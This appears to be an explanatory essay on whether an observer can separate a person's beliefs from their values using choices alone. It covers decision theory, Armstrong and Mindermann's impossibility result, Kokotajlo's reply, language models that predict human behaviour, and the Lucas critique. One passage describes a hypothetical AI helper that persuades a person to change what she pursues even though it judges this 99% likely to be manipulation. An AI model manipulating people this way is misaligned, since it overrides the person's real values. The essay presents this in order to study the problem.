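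Baccelli's 2019 paper also applies the proof to people who do not maximise expected utility. Some models describe a cautious person who has several probability estimates in mind and judges each option by whichever estimate makes it look worst. This person then judges different options by different probabilities, much as someone who can influence the facts does. If the estimates vary enough, an observer can infer the whole set from the person's choices, provided that the worth of money depends only on the state and not also on the option chosen. However, the set may reflect the person's dislike of uncertainty as well as their beliefs. If a person maximises expected utility, which many theorists regard as the standard of rationality, an observer still cannot separate their beliefs from their values at all by looking at their choices.

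### Preferences that nobody could act on

Edi Karni and David Schmeidler proposed collecting information beyond a person's choices. In their method, Cleo ranks outcomes such as "the water is contaminated and I have 1 more" and "the water is clean and I have 5 more", along with lotteries between such outcomes with stated probabilities. Because the probabilities are stated, her own beliefs don't affect her rankings. Her rankings show that a unit of money is worth 12.25 times as much to her when the water is contaminated.

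An observer can combine this with her ordinary bets. Her ticket price of 0.2 means she values a promise of 1 if the water is contaminated at a quarter of a promise of 1 if it is clean (0.2 against 0.8). This ratio is the odds of contamination multiplied by the relative worth of money. Dividing it by 12.25, her relative worth of money, gives odds of about 0.0204, or a probability of 0.02. For Ben, the relative worth of money is 1, so his odds are 0.25 and his probability is 0.2.

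The method also works for the cautious, ascetic and downhearted versions of Mr Smith. It can't recover the beliefs of the devastated one, but it does show that he ignores bets on his wife's death because he wouldn't care about money if she died, not because he thinks her death is impossible. The philosophers Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek imagined an extreme version of his case, a Zen monk who has many beliefs but is indifferent between all options. Elliott accepts that such a monk is conceivable, but still defends the view that the link between belief and preference is central to explaining how beliefs can be measured.

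The drawback is that nobody can choose between contaminated and clean water when the facts are already settled. Baccelli calls these rankings impossible choices, and argues in the 2017 paper that any complete solution will need something like them when the person has no influence over the facts. For people like Cleo this follows from the identity, since two people who make all the same choices have identical records of choices. Even Savage's assumption that a prize is worth the same in every state amounts to assuming that the person is indifferent between "50 and she lives" and "50 and she dies", which is also an impossible choice.

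The argument is less conclusive for people whose choices violate Savage's postulates, because those choices contain extra information. Baccelli gives an example of such a person, for whom an amount x is worth x, −x, √x or −√x, depending on which of four events happens. But no existing method can recover this person's beliefs from choices alone, and Baccelli conjectures that none could within Savage's framework.

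An economist therefore has to give up either identifying beliefs or Samuelson's restriction to choices. Some decision theorists give up identifying beliefs and work only with the products p(s)u(s, x), which are enough to predict many kinds of economic behaviour. Baccelli would rather relax the restriction, because too many results in economics depend on assumptions about what people believe.

### Betting on a proxy

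Tsakas proposes keeping ordinary bets and adding a second uncertain fact, called a proxy. In the main example, a man is paralysed by a neurological illness, and his wife would value money more if he recovered. She is indifferent about buying insurance that costs 10,000 and pays 100,000 if he remains paralysed. If money were worth the same to her either way, her indifference would mean she puts his chance of recovery at 0.9.

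Now suppose that he enters a drug trial, and that she knows he has a 50% chance of getting the drug and otherwise gets a placebo. The observer offers her bets on whether he got the drug, which are called off unless he recovers, and others which are called off unless he stays paralysed. The money from each bet changes hands in only one state of his health, so it doesn't matter that money is worth more to her in one state than in the other. Suppose these bets reveal that she thinks there is a 0.8 chance that he got the drug if he recovers, and a 0.4 chance if he doesn't. If r is her overall probability that he will recover,

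0.8r + 0.4(1 − r) = 0.5,

so r = 0.25. Her probability that he got the placebo and will recover is 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. Dividing this by the 0.5 chance of a placebo gives 0.1, which is her probability that he would recover without the drug. The insurance had suggested 0.9. The two figures fit together if money is worth 81 times as much to her when he recovers.

The method rests on four conditions:

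- Once she knows whether he has recovered, she doesn't care which treatment he got.
- Learning that he got the placebo would leave her belief about his recovery where it was before the trial.
- She accepts the announced 50% chance.
- She thinks the drug makes a difference.

If the first condition is true, her choices can confirm the last one, but Tsakas acknowledges that they cannot confirm the first three. The method is therefore compatible with Baccelli's argument. The method replaces the assumption that she values money equally in both states with assumptions that are easier to defend, and an observer who doubts them can look for another proxy.

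A bet on a proxy for contamination can also distinguish Ben from Cleo. Suppose they know that half the homes in their town get water from the north reservoir, but not whether theirs do. Both think that if their water is contaminated, there is a 0.9 chance it comes from that reservoir. For the overall chance to be a half, Ben must put the chance at 0.40 if the water is clean, and Cleo must put it at about 0.49. Each will pay that amount for a bet that pays 1 if their water comes from the north reservoir and is called off if the water is contaminated.

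The bet works only because both of them accept the figure of a half. Someone with Ben's values and his belief about contamination who thought that 57% of homes used the north reservoir could make exactly the same bets as Cleo. Small errors also change the answer a lot when the event is unlikely. If Cleo offered 0.48 instead of 0.49, the calculation would put her probability of contamination at nearly 0.05, more than twice the true figure. Tsakas lists other practical difficulties, including the mistakes that real people, unlike Cleo, can make when they update their beliefs or reason about conditional bets.

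## What changes when the person may also reason badly?

The methods so far require the observer to know how a person turns beliefs and values into choices. Ann, Ben and Cleo weigh the odds correctly, and even the noisy chooser errs according to a formula the observer knows. Real people also make systematic mistakes, and an observer rarely knows in advance which ones.

Suppose Dora stops at a shop every day and always buys a bottle of water from beside the till. Her brother thinks she likes bottled water. Her friend thinks she would be better off keeping the money, and that she buys the water only because it is in front of her.

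Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether unlimited observation could settle this kind of disagreement. They write the planner, in the broad sense, as a function p from reward functions to policies, so a decomposition of a policy π is a pair (p, R) with p(R) = π. Rewards lie between −1 and 1. The observer knows the environment and the whole policy, so can already predict everything the person will do. Dora's case has one state, the shop, and two actions, buying and skipping.

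### Any values fit any behaviour

Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. The planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives is one example, which proves the theorem. Observing π therefore doesn't rule out any reward function. It doesn't restrict the planner much either, since any planner that returns π for at least one reward function remains possible.

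The proof works just as well with a planner that maximises perfectly for every reward function except R, and returns π for R alone. It therefore doesn't depend on a planner that ignores its input, which one could object is not reasoning at all. A planner is a rule that gives a way of acting for every set of values a person might have had. Dora's behaviour shows what the rule returns for one set of values, and the observer can't see which set that is.

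Observing a second environment therefore doesn't help here, although it can resolve the ambiguity of reward shaping. Suppose the shop moves the bottle to a back shelf and Dora stops buying it. Her friend will say the display had been influencing her, but her brother can reply that she enjoys picking things up at the till. The experiment extends the known policy from one state to two, but the theorem holds for any number of states. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an example of David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without further assumptions.

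Noisy choices don't help either. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers people who compare two options at a time, and who may pay limited attention or lean towards one option by default. In its model, the log odds of choosing option i over option j are

β(vᵢ − vⱼ) + η,

where v is the reward of each option, β is the attention the person pays to the difference, and η is the default. Suppose Dora buys the bottle on 73% of days, which gives log odds of 1. With β = 1, buying could be worth 0.5 more to her than skipping, with a default of 0.5 towards buying. It could equally be worth 0.5 less, with a default of 1.5. For any rewards and any levels of attention, some set of defaults reproduces the data exactly, so more data of the same kind can't settle the matter. Assuming that there are no defaults would show that Dora prefers buying, because attention can't be negative, but not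 by how much.

When a person may reason badly, their beliefs are as uncertain as their values. Armstrong and Mindermann count false beliefs among the failures of planning, so if Dora wrongly thinks her tap water is contaminated, that belief is part of p, along with any weakness for displays. Separating the beliefs b from the reasoning, as in π = plan(R, b), only adds another unknown. By the same proof, for any values, beliefs and policy, some way of reasoning leads from those values and beliefs to that policy. Rawat and Rust note that an observer can identify beliefs more easily when the reward is known, as with a tennis server who gets 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. But the observer still has to know how the server reasons. A server who keeps aiming at an opponent's stronger side may have misjudged the opponent, or may have judged correctly and chosen badly.

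### How much a helper could lose

Suppose Dora's friend offers to do her shopping. The friend's regret is how much value Dora loses, by her own reward function, because the friend follows one policy instead of the best one:

Reg(π, R) = V*(R) − V(π, R).

Here V(π, R) is the expected total reward from following π, and V*(R) is the most that any policy could earn. For any policy π the friend might follow,

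max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R).

In words, some reward function makes the policy's regret at least half as large as regret can ever be.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues proved in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) that, for a machine whose reward signal may be false, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half the largest possible regret. Armstrong and Mindermann extended the result to people who may reason badly. The proof pairs each reward function with its opposite. Let R₀ be the reward function with the widest gap between the best policy, which earns M, and the worst, which earns m. The largest possible regret is M − m. A policy that earns V under R₀ earns −V under −R₀, where the best policy earns −m. Its regret is M − V under R₀ and V − m under −R₀. These add up to M − m, so at least one is half of M − m or more.

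In Dora's case, let R₀ be 1 for buying and −1 for skipping, so the largest possible regret is 2. If the friend always buys, the regret is 0 under R₀ and 2 under −R₀. Tossing a coin gives an expected regret of 1 under both. This is the lowest the friend can guarantee, and it requires no knowledge of Dora. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes a similar case in which only one of two states has any reward and a machine has no information about which one. The machine can do no better than alternate between them, which loses half of the attainable value.

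This theorem concerns the worst case. Everitt and colleagues call their version unsurprising, because if the signal can be false in any way, nothing connects it to the truth. A friend who thinks very few people systematically choose what they hate has good reason to buy the bottle instead of tossing a coin. But the theorem shows that this reason depends on the friend's opinion about people and can't come from Dora's behaviour alone.

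A helper that can also influence Dora could do more damage. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a machine that can change what a person pursues. Suppose leaving Dora alone is worth 0.5 to her, and the machine could persuade her to pursue something much easier to supply. It assigns a 99% chance that this is manipulation, in which case the outcome is worth 0.498 by her real values, and a 1% chance that the new pursuit is what she really values in that situation, in which case the outcome is worth 1. The expected value of persuading her is 0.99 × 0.498 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.503, so the machine persuades her despite the 99% chance it assigns to manipulation.

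### Absurd explanations that fit perfectly

Scientists often reject contrived explanations by preferring simple ones, a principle known as Occam's razor. To see whether this would help, Armstrong and Mindermann construct some absurd decompositions that can be written down briefly once the policy is known. They need three definitions:

- The indifferent planner returns π whatever the reward function is.
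- The greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The negative of a planner, −p, treats every reward as if its sign were reversed, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R).

Armstrong and Mindermann also define a reward function R_π that gives 1 for doing what the policy prescribes and 0 for anything else. The indifferent planner fits the policy with a reward of zero everywhere. The greedy planner fits it with R_π, and the negative of the greedy planner fits it with −R_π. They call these planner-reward pairs degenerate.

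Negation also works on any other decomposition. If p(R) = π, then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π, because the two reversals cancel.

Suppose the friend is right that buying is worth 0.2 to Dora and skipping is worth 0.5, but that the display adds 0.5 to the appeal of buying when she chooses. The table compares this account with four others that fit her behaviour equally well.

| Account | Reward for buying | Reward for skipping | How Dora chooses | What she loses by buying |
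|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's account | 0.2 | 0.5 | Adds 0.5 for the display, then takes the higher | 0.3 |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Buys whatever the rewards are | 0 |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | Takes the higher | 0 |
| Anti-greedy | −1 | 0 | Takes the lower | 1 |
| Friend's account, negated | −0.2 | −0.5 | Reverses the signs, then chooses as in the friend's account | 0 |

A helper who accepted the greedy or negated account would buy the bottle for Dora, and one who accepted the friend's or anti-greedy account would not. On the indifferent account, it wouldn't matter whether the helper bought it.

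### What Armstrong and Mindermann prove about simplicity

They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of an object. Any decomposition can be turned into the policy by applying p to R, which takes only a short extra piece of program. The policy can then be turned into any of the degenerate pairs with another short piece, since finding the largest of a list of rewards takes a simple loop. Together these steps give

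K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(simplest pair) + c,

where c is the length of the extra pieces. A similar argument shows that K(−p, −R) differs from K(p, R) by at most c.

Both results depend on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the single character "0" stood for the friend's account and every other account took millions of characters. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring c to be small, but acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

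They also consider other measures of simplicity. Counting a program's running time need not penalise the greedy account. Checking the reward of every action would mean running the policy once per action, but a planner that can read the reward function's program could recognise that it merely wraps the policy, and run the policy only once. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone, or of the reward function alone, fails because each degenerate pair has a very simple planner or a very simple reward function. Requiring the two to be similarly complex would exclude these pairs, but not a pair that uses the indifferent account in half of the states and the greedy account in the rest.

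Degenerate pairs that are "nearly as simple" may still get far less weight than the sensible pair. A standard way of applying Occam's razor gives each hypothesis a prior weight of 2^(−K), so an explanation that is 20 bits longer gets about a millionth of the weight. If the sensible pair were the shortest of all, even a modest c could make the degenerate pairs negligible. To show that Occam's razor would favour the degenerate pairs, Armstrong and Mindermann need the sensible pair to be longer, which they only conjecture.

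There are three arguments for the conjecture. The first is that people's biases are complicated. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and a full account would have to specify the size of this effect for every person and every product. The second is that behaviour alone doesn't settle what counts as a bias. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Slovic and Tversky found that people disagreed about what was rational in the Allais paradox, a well-known problem about choosing between gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing arguments. The third is that people have tried to define rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to infer values from behaviour.

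An earlier draft of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) derived the claim from an assumption that the biases are complex even for someone who knows the policy. In the published NeurIPS reviews, one reviewer objected that the draft did not justify this strong assumption, but found the authors' later explanation convincing. The reviewer considered the argument about simplicity the paper's main contribution, since Everitt and colleagues had already proved the regret bound.

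### Kokotajlo's reply

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo accepts that short programs can turn a policy into a degenerate pair, but rejects the arguments for the conjecture. He says they don't rule out that the sensible pair is the shortest way to produce the policy. If so, a degenerate pair built from the policy would have to contain the sensible pair, and would therefore be slightly longer.

This could happen in a larger version of Dora's shop. Suppose the shop sells 1,000 products and offers her two at a time, with one of them on display by the till. There are 999,000 such offers, so a list of her choices would take 999,000 bits. If her choices follow the rule in her friend's account, a program could instead store a value for each product and the size of the display effect. At 10 bits per number, that takes 10,010 bits plus a few lines of code. The greedy account can be made almost as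 short, but only by giving a reward of 1 for whatever this program selects. The friend's account is therefore an efficient summary when there are enough products, although it is needlessly elaborate in the single-state example, where "she buys" describes everything Dora does.

Kokotajlo answers each of the three arguments for the conjecture:

- The sensible pair may be complicated, but so is human behaviour, and only the difference in complexity matters.
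- The sensible pair does contain information that the policy lacks. But so does every particular way of producing the policy, including the shortest, whose length is the policy's complexity by definition.
- Nobody has found a simple route from behaviour to values, but physicists haven't finished their work either, and few people conclude that Occam's razor is useless in physics.

The answer to the first argument seems right. The answer to the second shows that extra information doesn't guarantee extra length, but the sensible pair may still be longer. On the third, a long history of failure is some evidence that the task is hard, but weak evidence about the length of a program nobody has written.

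### Would the argument also undermine physics?

Kokotajlo also thinks Armstrong and Mindermann's argument proves too much. Physicists explain events by combining laws with initial conditions, much as a decomposition combines a planner with a reward function. Physicists could also construct a degenerate pair, such as empty initial conditions and a law stating that everything that has happened happens. He argues that if simplicity can't rule out the degenerate accounts of Dora, it can't rule out this account of physical events either.

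Some commenters replied that physicists want to predict events, and a degenerate pair is enough for that, but someone trying to help Dora needs R itself. Kokotajlo answered that scientists also ask what would have happened in other circumstances, such as whether anyone would have launched nuclear weapons if the launch codes had been posted on the internet. Under the degenerate law, changing the initial conditions changes nothing, so posting the codes would have been harmless.

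This answer identifies a real similarity, but there is also a difference. Armstrong pointed out that a policy already specifies what the person would do in every circumstance, so the degenerate accounts of Dora predict all of her choices correctly. A physicist with unlimited data and computing power would have nothing left to learn about what happens in any circumstances, while someone who knew Dora's entire policy would still have to decide what she values. Another commenter noted that physicists see the same laws act on many states of the world. An observer sees Dora's planner act on only one reward function, which the observer never sees.

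The dispute about negation is similar. Kokotajlo argued that if simplicity can't distinguish (p, R) from (−p, −R), then in any field it can't distinguish a theory from a version with reversals that cancel out. Armstrong replied that Occam's razor works elsewhere, so this field must be different. That restates the disagreement more than it explains it. A better explanation is that the reversal matters here even though it doesn't affect predictions. Physicists could swap the words "positive" and "negative" for every electric charge without changing any prediction, and nobody would lose anything. Reversing the sign of Dora's rewards also leaves every prediction unchanged, but a helper who made that mistake would work against her.

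The result about negation therefore seems secure if the language is reasonable, and it doesn't depend on the conjecture. A program that takes the larger of two numbers is no shorter than one that takes the smaller, so we have no general reason to expect the correct sign to be simpler.

### Does knowing a person's biases take extra information?

Armstrong's main defence of the conjecture relies on the last column of the table. The sensible pair determines how much value a person loses through bad reasoning in each situation, and for a real human this is a complicated function. The indifferent and greedy accounts imply that the person never loses anything, and the anti-greedy account implies the same loss every time. He draws an analogy with two compressed files. One expands into a picture, and the other into the same picture and a second, detailed one. The file that contains both must be larger,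 unless the second picture follows easily from the first.

Kokotajlo objected that this argument assumes what it is meant to prove. If the shortest program that generates the policy works through the person's values and biases, then that program already contains both. Armstrong agreed that this was possible, but thought the failure to find a simple way of deriving biases from a policy was evidence against it. He also estimated that if n programs generate the policy and are no longer than the sensible one, picking out the sensible one would take about log₂ n more bits of information.

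The shop with 1,000 products suggests that each of them is partly right. Dora's values and the display effect are both in the shortest program, as Kokotajlo expects. But that program only adds 0.5 for a product on display and then picks the product with the higher total. It doesn't specify whether the 0.5 is a bias or a pleasure. Her friend can put it in the planner and her brother can put it in the reward function, and the two accounts will be almost the same length, so choosing the shortest program could recover all the right numbers without settling their disagreement. If 100 such influences affect a person's choices, and each could be a bias or a taste, there are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to draw the line, and specifying one takes 100 bits.

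The same problem arises in practice. *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning* considers a company that wants to remove clickbait, roughly, content that people are likely to click on but wouldn't ultimately want to see. Programmers can train a system to recognise it, but only by labelling examples themselves. Each label includes a judgment about whether a click reflects a preference or a weakness, and no record of clicks could supply that judgment.

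Simplicity may still settle some disputes. Kokotajlo imagines a person who claims to care about the poor but gives little, gives conspicuously and gives to ineffective causes. Each fact could come from a separate mistake, or all of them could come from a wish to look caring. Most people would prefer the second explanation because it is simpler, and it might well be correct. But Kokotajlo suspects that Occam's razor is insufficient overall. He expects the shortest account of a human being to have many parts that don't divide neatly into a planner and a reward function. People would then have to debate which parts a helpful AI should respect and which it should improve on. He also worries that the very shortest program might be bizarre, such as one that simulates a universe with simple laws until its inhabitants happen to write down the person's policy.

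### What people say and feel

One commenter thought Armstrong and Mindermann had left out the most obvious evidence, what people say about themselves. A statement like "if I were more rational, I would be exercising instead of watching TV" seems to give information about the speaker's values and reasoning as well as their behaviour. Armstrong answered that speaking is also an action, and that an observer needs some assumption to tell whether the speaker is sincere and correct.

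He is right about the logic, because if Dora says she wishes she hadn't bought the bottles, the greedy account can be kept by adding a reward for saying so. But the objection matters in practice, because assuming that people are often sincere about what they want is much less demanding than listing all their biases. Kokotajlo agreed that this was an important difference between people and physics, since the natural world doesn't comment on its own laws.

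In the comments on Armstrong's post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, another commenter proposed using common-sense tests to rule out wrong reward functions. That morning, the commenter had used a knife to make a sandwich when they could have used it for self-harm. The negated accounts imply that the commenter wanted the worse outcome, which the commenter considered reason enough to discard them. Armstrong replied that ruling out any particular reward function takes at most one bit of information, but that a vast number of other wrong ones would remain. Adding enough tests to exclude them all would amount to writing the right reward function by hand. The commenter thought each test would exclude a large class of reward functions at once, and neither convinced the other. In *other versions of no free lunch in value learning*, Armstrong guesses that a few assumptions are probably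 enough, though maybe more than some optimists believe.

Seeing inside the person's head would reveal her motive only if we knew what the things in it represented. For the poker player who may want either to win or to lose, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine two programs she might be running. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. The other estimates it from her opponent's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. Someone who could read the programs could tell her motive even if her play was the same. But this works only if a variable labelled as the chance of winning really represents that chance, and the parts of a brain have no labels.

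A commenter called Veedrac raised a deeper objection, using two chess programs as an example. One picks the move with the highest score, and the other reverses all the scores and picks the lowest. If the second program runs on a computer that also reverses how it stores positive and negative numbers, the same wires will be active in both machines. The difference between trying to win and trying to lose but failing would then exist only in the description. Veedrac concluded that the result about negation concerns descriptions of people, and that a physical person who competently seeks good outcomes might still be simpler than one who incompetently seeks bad ones.

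Armstrong accepted the premise but rejected the conclusion. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, he argues that a preference is always an interpretation that people adopt for a purpose, never a fact about the world. People agree about one another's preferences because evolution gave them similar ways of interpreting behaviour. In his view, an AI without those instincts could predict everyone perfectly and would "not be wrong" to conclude that humans are fully rational.

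Veedrac replied that anyone can design a temperature scale on which hotter things get lower numbers, but some things are still hotter than others. In the same way, Dora's suffering might be bad for her whether an observer scores it as positive or negative. If so, Armstrong's claim that preferences are only interpretations is too strong, but the theorem still holds, because it concerns what an observer can infer from her policy. An observer would need some other way to find out which of her states are suffering.

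## When can choices be predicted without separating values from beliefs?

The shop can order the right number of bottles without finding out whether Dora likes bottled water or merely gives in to the display. Her brother's and her friend's accounts predict the same purchases at that till, so any method of scoring forecasts will give them the same score. A third model could make the same predictions without representing values or beliefs at all. A forecaster who only needs to predict choices within the range of the data can therefore ignore the distinction without losing accuracy.

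Researchers have begun to find out how wide that range can be by training language models to predict what people do.

### Predicting people in experiments

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built Centaur by further training an existing language model, Llama 3.1 70B, on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, which contain more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. Centaur takes an experiment's instructions and everything a participant has done so far, and gives a probability for each possible next response. The researchers did not build in separate parts for values, beliefs and reasoning.

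Binz and colleagues trained a model called Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. The score is the average of −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the person's actual response, so lower is better. Guessing between two options scores 0.69. Centaur scored 0.44, equivalent to giving each actual response a probability of 64%. Specialised psychological models scored 0.56, or 57%, and Centaur beat them in all but one experiment. One of these models, prospect theory, has separate terms for how people value outcomes and how they weigh probabilities, unlike Centaur.

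Three further tests used experiments that were not in the training data. The first replaced a familiar story about spaceships with one about magic carpets. In the second, people chose repeatedly between three uncertain options, whereas the training data had included games with two options and with more than three. The third tested logical reasoning, which the training data had left out.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised model |
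|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| New story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | None available |

Centaur did best each time, though its score on logical reasoning is equivalent to giving each response a probability of only 19%. The comparison may also be unfair to the specialised models. Binz and colleagues fitted one set of parameters per model to all participants, but Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, point out that researchers usually fit such models to each participant separately.

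Namazova and colleagues mainly object that predicting the next choice is easier than it looks. Suppose a person chooses repeatedly between two slot machines, and halfway through the better machine becomes the worse one. A model that predicts the person will repeat their last choice will be right most of the time, but when it plays by itself, it may stay with one machine indefinitely. When Namazova and colleagues had Centaur play a game like this, it switched only weakly, and in some runs it never switched. Llama predicted the next choice less accurately, but it switched more appropriately when it played by itself.

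The two groups disagree about a second game, in which people explore more when they have more choices left. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur, playing by itself, earned and explored about as much as people did. Namazova and colleagues found that its play did not change with the number of remaining choices in the way people's does. They also found that a specialised model was better than Centaur at both predicting people and playing like them on a card-sorting test outside the training data.

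A forecast of a person's next choice can draw on their earlier choices, which already reflect what they want and believe. There are no earlier choices to draw on when predicting how people will act from the start in an unfamiliar situation. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) found Centaur's simulations useful for developing theories about a close variant of a task in its training data, but the paper's appendix recommends using human participants for tasks that differ more from that data.

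### Predicting a particular person

Centaur learned mainly what people in general do. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tested predictions about specific individuals. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, and they also answered surveys and played games for real money. The researchers then gave a language model (Claude Opus 5.5 in the revised paper) information about one person at a time and asked it to answer 150 questions from the General Social Survey as that person would. They withheld the person's own answer to each question.

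Guessing the most common answer was right 59.3% of the time, and telling the model the person's age, race, politics and so on raised this only to 60.4%. When the model had both the interview and the person's other survey answers, it was right 72.8% of the time. Participants gave the same answer two weeks later 79.5% of the time, so the extra information closed about two thirds of the gap between guessing the most common answer and matching the person's own consistency.

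The interview and survey answers didn't help predict choices in the games, such as how much money to share. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.29 with those answers, 0.27 with demographic facts alone, and 0.28 for guessing the average choice. People's own choices two weeks later differed from their original ones by 0.21. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express but not how those values turn into behaviour when money or reputation is at stake. If so, the model had a good deal of information about the participants' values but too little about their planners.

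Good accuracy can also come from knowing about people in general. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) reconstructed 12 behavioural studies using simulations of 2,058 Americans, each based on more than 500 of the person's answers. In earlier tests, these simulations had correctly predicted 71.7% of withheld answers, about 88% of the accuracy people achieve when they repeat their own answers. In the reconstructed studies, they could reproduce average effects but gave little information about which individuals would differ from the average. This is possible because shuffling the predicted answers among the participants would leave every average the same while removing all the information about individuals. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports a similar problem with predicting personality questionnaire results from people's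 writing. Many of the models had low average errors because their predictions stayed close to what is typical of people in general.

*Cross-Centaur* (Asano, Suganuma and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether knowing how a person chose in one task helps predict their choices in another. About 600 people each did tasks from two of four families: learning from rewards, weighing risks and delays, finding patterns, and dealing with others. The researchers trained a smaller language model to predict a person's choices in one task from that person's choices in another. They then gave the model a different person's choices instead, or none.

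| Family of the predicted task | Same person's choices | Another person's choices | No choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from rewards | 0.774 | 0.798 | 0.810 |
| Risks and delays | 0.790 | 0.858 | 0.889 |
| Finding patterns | 0.780 | 0.786 | 0.804 |
| Dealing with others | 1.065 | 1.119 | 1.125 |

Giving the model choices from the right person improved its predictions in every family of tasks. The improvement was largest for tasks with risks and delays, where the typical probability given to the actual choice rose by about 7%. These tests involved new people, but the tasks had been included in training. When Asano and colleagues left the task being predicted out of this training, the new model beat their version of Centaur on nine of the twelve tasks, but its average advantage across all twelve was only about 0.006.

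These systems can all predict a person's answer without identifying whether it comes from a value or a belief. Their accuracy falls when the task is unfamiliar, but the tests don't measure how much of that fall could be prevented by explicitly separating values from beliefs.

### When a policy changes what people believe

Ann and Ben will each pay up to 2 for a bottle of water to avoid the risk from tap water. That price is pL, where p is how likely they think the water is to harm them and L is how bad they think the harm would be, in money. Their past purchases reveal pL, but not p or L separately. If the town installs a filter that both think halves the risk, a forecaster can halve pL and predict that each will now pay up to 1. But if both instead believe an announcement that the filter has cut the risk to 0.001, Ann will pay up to 0.10 and Ben only 0.01. To predict this, the forecaster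 needs to know L for each of them, because the announcement replaces p and leaves L unchanged.

The economist Robert Lucas made a general argument of this kind in 1976. People's behaviour depends partly on what they expect the government to do, so a pattern that held under one policy may disappear under another. This is known as the Lucas critique. In symbols, let θ stand for whatever the policy leaves alone, such as people's preferences, and ψ for the policy itself, so that behaviour in situation x is f(x; θ, ψ). A reduced-form model fitted under the old policy ψ₀ learns g(x) = f(x; θ, ψ₀). Under a new policy ψ₁, its error is

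f(x; θ, ψ₁) − f(x; θ, ψ₀),

and more data from the old policy will not reduce it. A structural model estimates θ separately and puts in the new ψ. As *DSGE as a Structured World Model* (2026) makes explicit, this works only if θ really does stay the same when the policy changes.

Two structural models can also fit the old data equally well and disagree about the new policy. *A Note on the Identification Step* (2026) corrects a published example in which two models of an economy predict the same data under the central bank's current rule. In one model, if the bank stops responding to output, the immediate effect of a demand shock on output roughly doubles, from 1.70 to 3.51. The other model gives different forecasts under the new rule, and no data from the current rule could show which model is right. The earlier reward shaping case was similar, since the observer's mistake did no harm until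 "move" stopped working.

Economists disagree about how much the Lucas critique matters in practice. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) cites an argument by Leeper and Zha that a forecaster can ignore it when a policy change is small, because the public would take a long time to notice. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026) describes conflicting evidence about larger changes. Rudebusch found that the critique had only modest importance for models of monetary policy, and thought it unlikely that his tests had missed a large effect. Lindé had earlier found that a standard test couldn't detect the problem in small samples. Estrella and Fuhrer found that some models in which people look ahead may be less stable than models that extrapolate from the past. Including expectations in a model therefore doesn't guarantee better forecasts,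 since the modeller may describe them wrongly.

### Forecasting the effect of a school subsidy

In 1997 Mexico began a programme called PROGRESA, which paid poor families if their children attended school regularly. The payments averaged about a quarter of family income. The government randomly assigned 506 villages either to the programme or to a comparison group, so economists could check a forecast against what happened.

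In *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model of Child Schooling and Fertility*, Todd and Wolpin (2003) estimated a structural model using only data from comparison families, who received no subsidy, and from the other families before their payments started. The direct cost of school had not varied in a way that would let a reduced-form model forecast the effect of a subsidy, but the amount children could earn by working had varied.

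A simplified version with one child and one decision shows why this is useful. Suppose a family has an income of 200, the child could earn 50, and the subsidy is 20. The family can have 220 with the child in school, or 250 with the child at work. A family without a subsidy faces the same choice if its income is 220 and its child could earn 30. In general, with income m, child's wage w and subsidy s, the two options are worth

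U(m + s, school) and U(m + w, work),

which are exactly the options of an unsubsidised family with income m + s and child's wage w − s. If the two families have the same values, the behaviour of the second predicts what the first will do. Todd and Wolpin's full model is much richer. In it, parents also decide when to have children, and they plan years ahead under uncertainty.

The model's predictions closely matched the experimental results. Todd and Wolpin then used the model to forecast the effects of policies that nobody had tried, such as a bonus for finishing junior secondary school and a payment with no attendance requirement.

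The forecast still relied on assumptions about values and beliefs. It assumed that parents valued a peso of subsidy as much as a peso their child earned. Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago, who studied the same programme, allowed the subsidy and the child's earnings to have different effects, but they had to use data from after the programme began. Todd and Wolpin also assumed that the comparison families did not expect to join the programme later. If those families had expected to join, their behaviour would have changed in 1998 but not in 1997, when the programme had not yet reached any of the villages. The model fitted both years about equally well, which is some evidence that the families did not expect to join.

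Earlier tests had mixed results. When a firm offered older workers a bonus to retire, a structural model based on data from before the offer forecast their response better than a purely statistical one. In a study of young men's careers, the structural model forecast white-collar employment better but blue-collar employment worse. Rawat and Rust note that a reduced-form model can also do well if past policies varied enough.

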